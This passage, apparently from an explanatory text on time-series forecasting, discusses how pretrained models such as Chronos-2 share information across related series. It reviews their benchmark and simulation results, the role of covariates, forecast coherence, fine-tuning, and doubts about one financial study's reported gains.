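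The very large node errors of top-down forecasting are a poor measure of the value of global models. The method's mean absolute error at the nodes was 7.79, almost the same as its RMSE, so the misses were nearly constant in size. This suggests that the errors came more from wrong shares than from missed changes in load. Triebe and colleagues did not fit fully separate models to the nodes, so the size of the gain from sharing is unknown. Each node already had its own trend and seasonal pattern, which may also have left less heterogeneity for the three groups to correct.

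## Can a pretrained model share information without being fitted to the group?

The global models described so far learn from the same group of series they forecast. A pretrained forecasting model is also global, but its training data are millions of series from other sources.

Most early pretrained models apply patterns learned from other data sets but process each series alone, so they ignore related series, such as those from other stores in the same chain. Amazon's Chronos-2 can use both the learned patterns and the related series. Ansari, Shchur and colleagues (2025) introduced it in the technical report *Chronos-2*, and Ansari, Shchur and colleagues (2026) tested it further in a longer paper of the same name. Of the ten pretrained models listed in the 2025 report, only Chronos-2 can share information across separate but related series.

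### Patterns from other data sets

Chronos-2 has 120 million parameters. Its training data include 10 million artificial series and about 50 million made by mixing real ones, such as electricity use, weather records and Wikipedia page views. Training adjusts the parameters to minimise quantile loss at 21 quantiles, and after that they stay fixed. The model can continue a weekly cycle in a new series because so many training series had one.

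Real data sets of related series are scarce, so everything the model learned about relationships between series came from artificial data. The researchers took unrelated series and linked them into about 12 million groups of 2 to 32 series. In some groups, every series is a weighted sum of the same original series, which is the factor equation $Y=FX$ with random loadings. In other groups, some series are sums of other series or depend on their past values.

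Before processing a series, the model subtracts the mean of its history, divides by its standard deviation and compresses extreme values. It reverses these steps at the end. The level of store D's forecast therefore depends heavily on D's own four weeks, much as in Chapados's model. Ansari and colleagues warn that accuracy falls when a series has fewer than about ten observations. The model also doesn't accept fixed descriptions, such as a store's size, so it can't use them for a cold start.

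### Attention across series

The model cuts each history into patches of 16 time steps and turns each patch into a vector, a list of numbers that describes it. The period to be forecast gets patches too, which start out empty. The network's layers then update all the vectors by *attention*, a kind of weighted averaging. In simplified form, the average for series $i$ is

$$z_i=\sum_j a_{ij}\,v_j,\qquad a_{ij}=\frac{\exp(q_i'k_j)}{\sum_m\exp(q_i'k_m)}$$

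where $q$, $k$ and $v$ are transformations of each vector that the model learned in training. The product $q_i'k_j$ scores how relevant series $j$ is to series $i$. If three stores have scores of 2, 1 and 0, their weights are 67%, 24% and 9%.

Two kinds of attention alternate. Time attention averages over the patches of one series. Group attention averages over all the series in a group at the same time position. Together, they could help store D in two steps:

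1. Time attention lets the empty patch for next winter at store A draw on A's earlier winters.
2. Group attention lets the empty patch for next winter at store D draw on that patch at store A.

The forecaster groups series by giving them the same label. By default, each separate series gets its own label and the model forecasts it alone. The training groups had at most 32 series, but Ansari and colleagues saw benefits in groups of up to about 256.

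Pretraining resembles a prior that the developers estimated from other data sets and fixed before the new group arrived. Group attention then adapts the forecasts to the group, as a hierarchical prior does. But this is only an analogy, because attention, unlike the shrinkage formula, isn't guaranteed to give a store's own data more weight as its history grows, and the model doesn't output an estimate of the spread between stores.

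Some evidence supports the analogy with factors. Choi and colleagues, who ran the shared-factor simulation described earlier, tested whether a linear formula could recover the factor from Chronos-2's internal vector for the target series. When only one of 16 companion series followed the factor, the formula explained 77% of the factor's variance. When all 16 did, it explained about 10 percentage points more. The network therefore computes something related to the factor, but this doesn't show that it uses the result as a factor model would.

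### Related series or covariates?

Ansari and colleagues tested Chronos-2 on fev-bench, a set of 100 forecasting tasks from fields such as energy, retail and economics. Each method's skill score is the typical percentage by which its error is lower than the seasonal naive forecast's. Its win rate is the share of comparisons with other methods, across all the tasks, in which it has the lower error. Switching on group attention raised Chronos-2's win rate by 10.7 percentage points and its skill score by 4.1.

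These gains don't all come from related series. The model also uses group attention for covariates, such as promotions, holidays or the weather. Of the 100 tasks, 68 have covariates, several target series or both. In the 2025 report, the largest gains over other models were on tasks with covariates.

A second experiment gives a rough idea of the split by comparing the normal version of Chronos-2 with one trained without any exchange between series, both at the same stage of training. The other two benchmarks in the table consist mainly of single series without covariates, where group attention can only draw on other series of the same kind. The last column converts the skill scores into a change in error.

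| Benchmark | Skill score without group attention | With it | Reduction in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| fev-bench, 100 tasks | 31.1 | 35.2 | 6% |
| Chronos-Bench-II, 27 tasks, mostly short histories | 23.4 | 25.0 | 2% |
| GIFT-Eval, 97 tasks, mostly long histories | 27.2 | 28.1 | 1% |

Sharing between similar series thus seems to be worth one or two per cent on average, and more when histories are short. The benchmarks differ in other ways, so the remaining four points on fev-bench can't all be credited to covariates.

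Much of the model's performance came from artificial training data. A version trained only on such data scored 32.9 on fev-bench, while a version trained only on real series, and therefore never on related series, scored 28.9.

The paper's most striking result comes from covariates alone. At the median of 1,582 German river catchments, Chronos-2 explained 15% of the variance in daily flow when it used only past flow, and 68% when it also had rainfall, temperature and sunlight. But the model received the actual weather for the test year, which a real forecaster would have to predict.

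Choi and colleagues show how much can go wrong at that step, using daily sales and customer numbers from the Rossmann drugstore chain. When Chronos-2 forecast both from their histories, its 80% intervals for sales contained the actual figure 76.5% of the time. When they fed the model's own central forecast of customer numbers back in as if it were known, that share fell to 37.4%. Averaging over 100 possible paths for customer numbers raised it to 73.9%. All five models in the study had the same problem, to different degrees.

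### German prices and European flu

Two case studies by Ansari and colleagues use no covariates, so any gain from joint forecasting must come from the other series.

The first covers 110 components of German consumer prices from 2021 to 2025. When Chronos-2 forecast each component alone, it was about as accurate as ARIMA or exponential smoothing. When it forecast related components together, such as all the food items, it beat both methods in most cases, at horizons of three and twelve months.

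The researchers report a very small probability that chance explains this ($p<0.001$), but the test treats every component in every year as separate evidence. The study used only five forecast dates, and German prices surged broadly in 2022, so the true uncertainty is larger. The researchers also describe the margins between methods as tight.

The second case study forecasts respiratory infections and flu-like illness in 31 European countries. It compares Chronos-2 with a demanding benchmark that combines forecasts from several specialist teams for the European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control. Even when it forecast each country alone, Chronos-2 was competitive with the benchmark one week ahead and more accurate at longer horizons. Forecasting the countries jointly improved accuracy further, possibly because outbreaks often reach some countries earlier than others, so data from the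 early countries could help forecast the rest. But the 67 forecast dates ran from October 2024 to January 2026, so they cover only one full winter and part of another.

### Forecasts that nearly add up

Chronos-2 isn't given information about which series are sums of others, but it can infer some of this from the data. Ansari and colleagues tested it on two sets of Australian tourism series and measured the gap between the direct forecast of each total and the sum of its bottom-level forecasts. In the earlier two-region example, the direct forecast for the country was 100 and the regional forecasts summed to 90, so the gap would be 10%.

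| | Average gap, separate forecasts | Average gap, joint forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| 89 quarterly series | 3.8% | 2.0% |
| 555 monthly series | 15.2% | 4.4% |

Some of the artificial training groups included series that were sums of other series, so the model had examples to learn from. But it doesn't force its forecasts to add up, so anyone who needs coherent forecasts still has to reconcile them.

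A small gap also doesn't mean the forecasts are accurate. The seasonal naive forecast has no gap, because last year's figures add up. Accuracy after reconciliation is more relevant. Ansari and colleagues made the forecasts coherent by summing the bottom-level forecasts, and Chronos-2 then had a lower median quantile loss than ARIMA, exponential smoothing and a neural network built for this purpose. They did not compare it with minimum trace reconciliation.

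Chronos-2 forecasts quantiles for each series at each date but gives no joint distribution, so its intervals for individual stores don't determine the interval for their total. To get that interval, the forecaster has to forecast the total directly or model the dependence between stores separately.

### Simulations with a known answer

Benchmarks show whether extra series improved a forecast, but seldom how much improvement was possible. Choi and colleagues therefore simulated series for which they knew the best possible forecast. They tested five pretrained models that accept several series: Chronos-2, Google's TimesFM-3, TiRex-2, $t_0$ and CITRAS-FM.

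In one test, the target series is a noisy copy of another series, delayed by eight steps, so the other series' past contains everything needed to forecast the target's next eight steps. The table shows the three models' mean absolute errors in one version of this test.

| | Target's history only | Both histories |
|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2 | 0.795 | 0.524 |
| TimesFM-3 | 0.795 | 0.791 |
| TiRex-2 | 0.796 | 0.794 |
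| Best possible | 0.798 | 0.479 |

Chronos-2 achieved most of the possible improvement, while TimesFM-3 and TiRex-2 achieved almost none. In similar simulations, a sparse linear regression fitted only to the series' own past scored 0.49.

Chronos-2 did much worse with occasional signals. In another test, a brief pulse in one series raises or lowers the target after a fixed delay, and the history contains nine examples. Choi and colleagues compared forecasts with and without a final pulse, and scored the difference so that 1 is the full response and 0 is none. For delays of 32 to 128 steps, Chronos-2 averaged 0.02 in the version they examined most closely. TimesFM-3 scored between 0.50 and 0.70 when the pulse and the response coincided, but between 0.05 and 0.15 when the response came four steps later.

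A regression fitted to each history scored between 0.67 and 0.78 at every delay. Its form gave it an advantage by assuming that pulses cause delayed responses, but it had to estimate the delay and the shape of the response from the same data. The pretrained models' weakness matters most when one series leads another, because the useful signal is then in the leading series' past values.

The shared-factor simulation tests whether models can ignore series that don't help. Each entry is the reduction in mean absolute error compared with using only the target's history.

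| | One useful companion | 16 useful companions | One useful, 15 irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2 | 2.1% | 2.9% | 0.8% |
| TimesFM-3 | 1.6% | 4.2% | 1.6% |
| TiRex-2 | 1.0% | 1.4% | 0.1% |
| $t_0$ | 2.0% | 3.0% | 1.4% |
| CITRAS-FM | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.2% |
| Fitted state-space model | 2.4% | 5.2% | 2.2% |

Adding irrelevant series removed more than half of Chronos-2's gain and nearly all of TiRex-2's, but did not reduce TimesFM-3's. Even adding exact copies of the useful companion, which contain no new information, reduced Chronos-2's gain to 1.2%. Chronos-2's results varied considerably between simulations, so its exact losses are uncertain. The two best-known models have almost opposite strengths here. TimesFM-3 combined many noisy companions well and ignored irrelevant ones, but failed to use the delayed copy.

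### Stocks and interest rates

In *Multivariate Financial Forecasting using the Chronos Time Series Foundation Models*, Das, Goyal and Yadav (2026) also found that mixing unlike series made forecasts less accurate, but the gains they reported from sharing look implausibly large. They used Chronos-2 to forecast seven large US technology stocks and ten US Treasury interest rates, one and three months ahead. Joint forecasts were more accurate than separate ones for all 17 series. The average percentage error for stocks fell from 8.4% to 7.1%, and the average RMSE for interest rates fell from 0.187 to 0.042 percentage points.

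The second figure is hard to believe because the RMSE for the ten-year rate fell from 0.218 to 0.034 points, and that rate often moves by more than 0.034 points in a single day. The model may have received the future values of the other rates as known covariates, but Das and colleagues neither confirm nor rule this out. The errors fit this explanation, since joint forecasts were most accurate for rates in the middle of the range, such as seven and ten years, which lie between close neighbours, and least accurate for the three-month rate at the end. Until this is settled, the study is weak evidence for the size of any gain, including the gain for stocks.

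Grouping interest rates with stocks, rather than on their own, raised the RMSE for nine of the ten rates, including a rise of about 10% for the three-month rate. Results for stocks were mixed, with the RMSE rising by 1% for Apple and falling by 5% for Alphabet. Ansari and colleagues likewise warn that sharing can make forecasts worse when series are unrelated or have very different dynamics. They recommend testing on past data with and without sharing, which is quick because neither version needs training.

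### What fine-tuning adds

A forecaster with enough data can also fine-tune a pretrained model, which means continuing to train it on the group at hand. Laglil, Pracca and colleagues (2026), in *Foundation Models and Fine-Tuning*, tried several ways of doing this on data from different fields and found that fine-tuning consistently improved accuracy.

On the river data, Chronos-2 without fine-tuning explained 68% of the variance in flow at the median catchment, compared with 90% for an ensemble of neural networks designed for the task. After fine-tuning on 30 years of data from the same catchments, it matched the ensemble, but by then it had been fitted to the group.

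A fine-tuned model may also fail to apply a relationship beyond the delays it was trained on. Choi and colleagues fine-tuned Chronos-2 on simulated pulses with delays of up to 48 steps. Within that range, the model's average response score rose from 0.21 to 1.02, close to the correct size, although the shape of the response was still imperfect. The score was only 0.10 at a delay of 64 steps and about zero at 80. Fine-tuning also raised the model's quantile loss on 26 ordinary forecasting tasks by about 11%.

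### No clear leader

On fev-bench, Chronos-2 had a skill score of 35.5 for point forecasts, ahead of TimesFM-2.5 at 30.3 and TiRex at 30.0. Both TimesFM-2.5 and TiRex process each series alone, but their successors can process related series together. Choi and colleagues compared the newer models on three real tasks. Each model forecast a series from its own history and that of one related series. The table gives quantile losses relative to the error of a seasonal naive forecast.

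| | Electricity load, with temperature | Wind power, with wind speed | Shop sales, with customer numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2 | 0.968 | 0.828 | **0.459** |
| TimesFM-3 | 0.954 | 0.807 | 0.490 |
| TiRex-2 | **0.930** | 0.735 | 0.520 |
| $t_0$ | 0.957 | **0.732** | 0.475 |
| CITRAS-FM | 0.990 | 0.802 | 0.527 |

A different model performed best on each task. Three tasks are too few to establish a ranking, and the study limited histories to 512 observations, although Chronos-2 can use 8,192. MACROCAST, a smaller model from Carriero and colleagues, was slightly more accurate than Chronos-2 on monthly US economic data.

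Speed is a stronger argument for these models. Chronos-2 forecasts 100 series in 0.8 seconds on a mid-range GPU, so 100 million series would take about nine days. Bai and Chu's simpler model would take about as long on one ordinary CPU core.

None of these studies compares a pretrained model with a hierarchical prior. The German price study comes closest, because one of its benchmarks was a Bayesian vector autoregression with a Minnesota-style prior, whose centre is fixed in advance. Ansari and colleagues call exponential smoothing the strongest benchmark in that study, so the Bayesian model apparently did no better than a separate model for each price.
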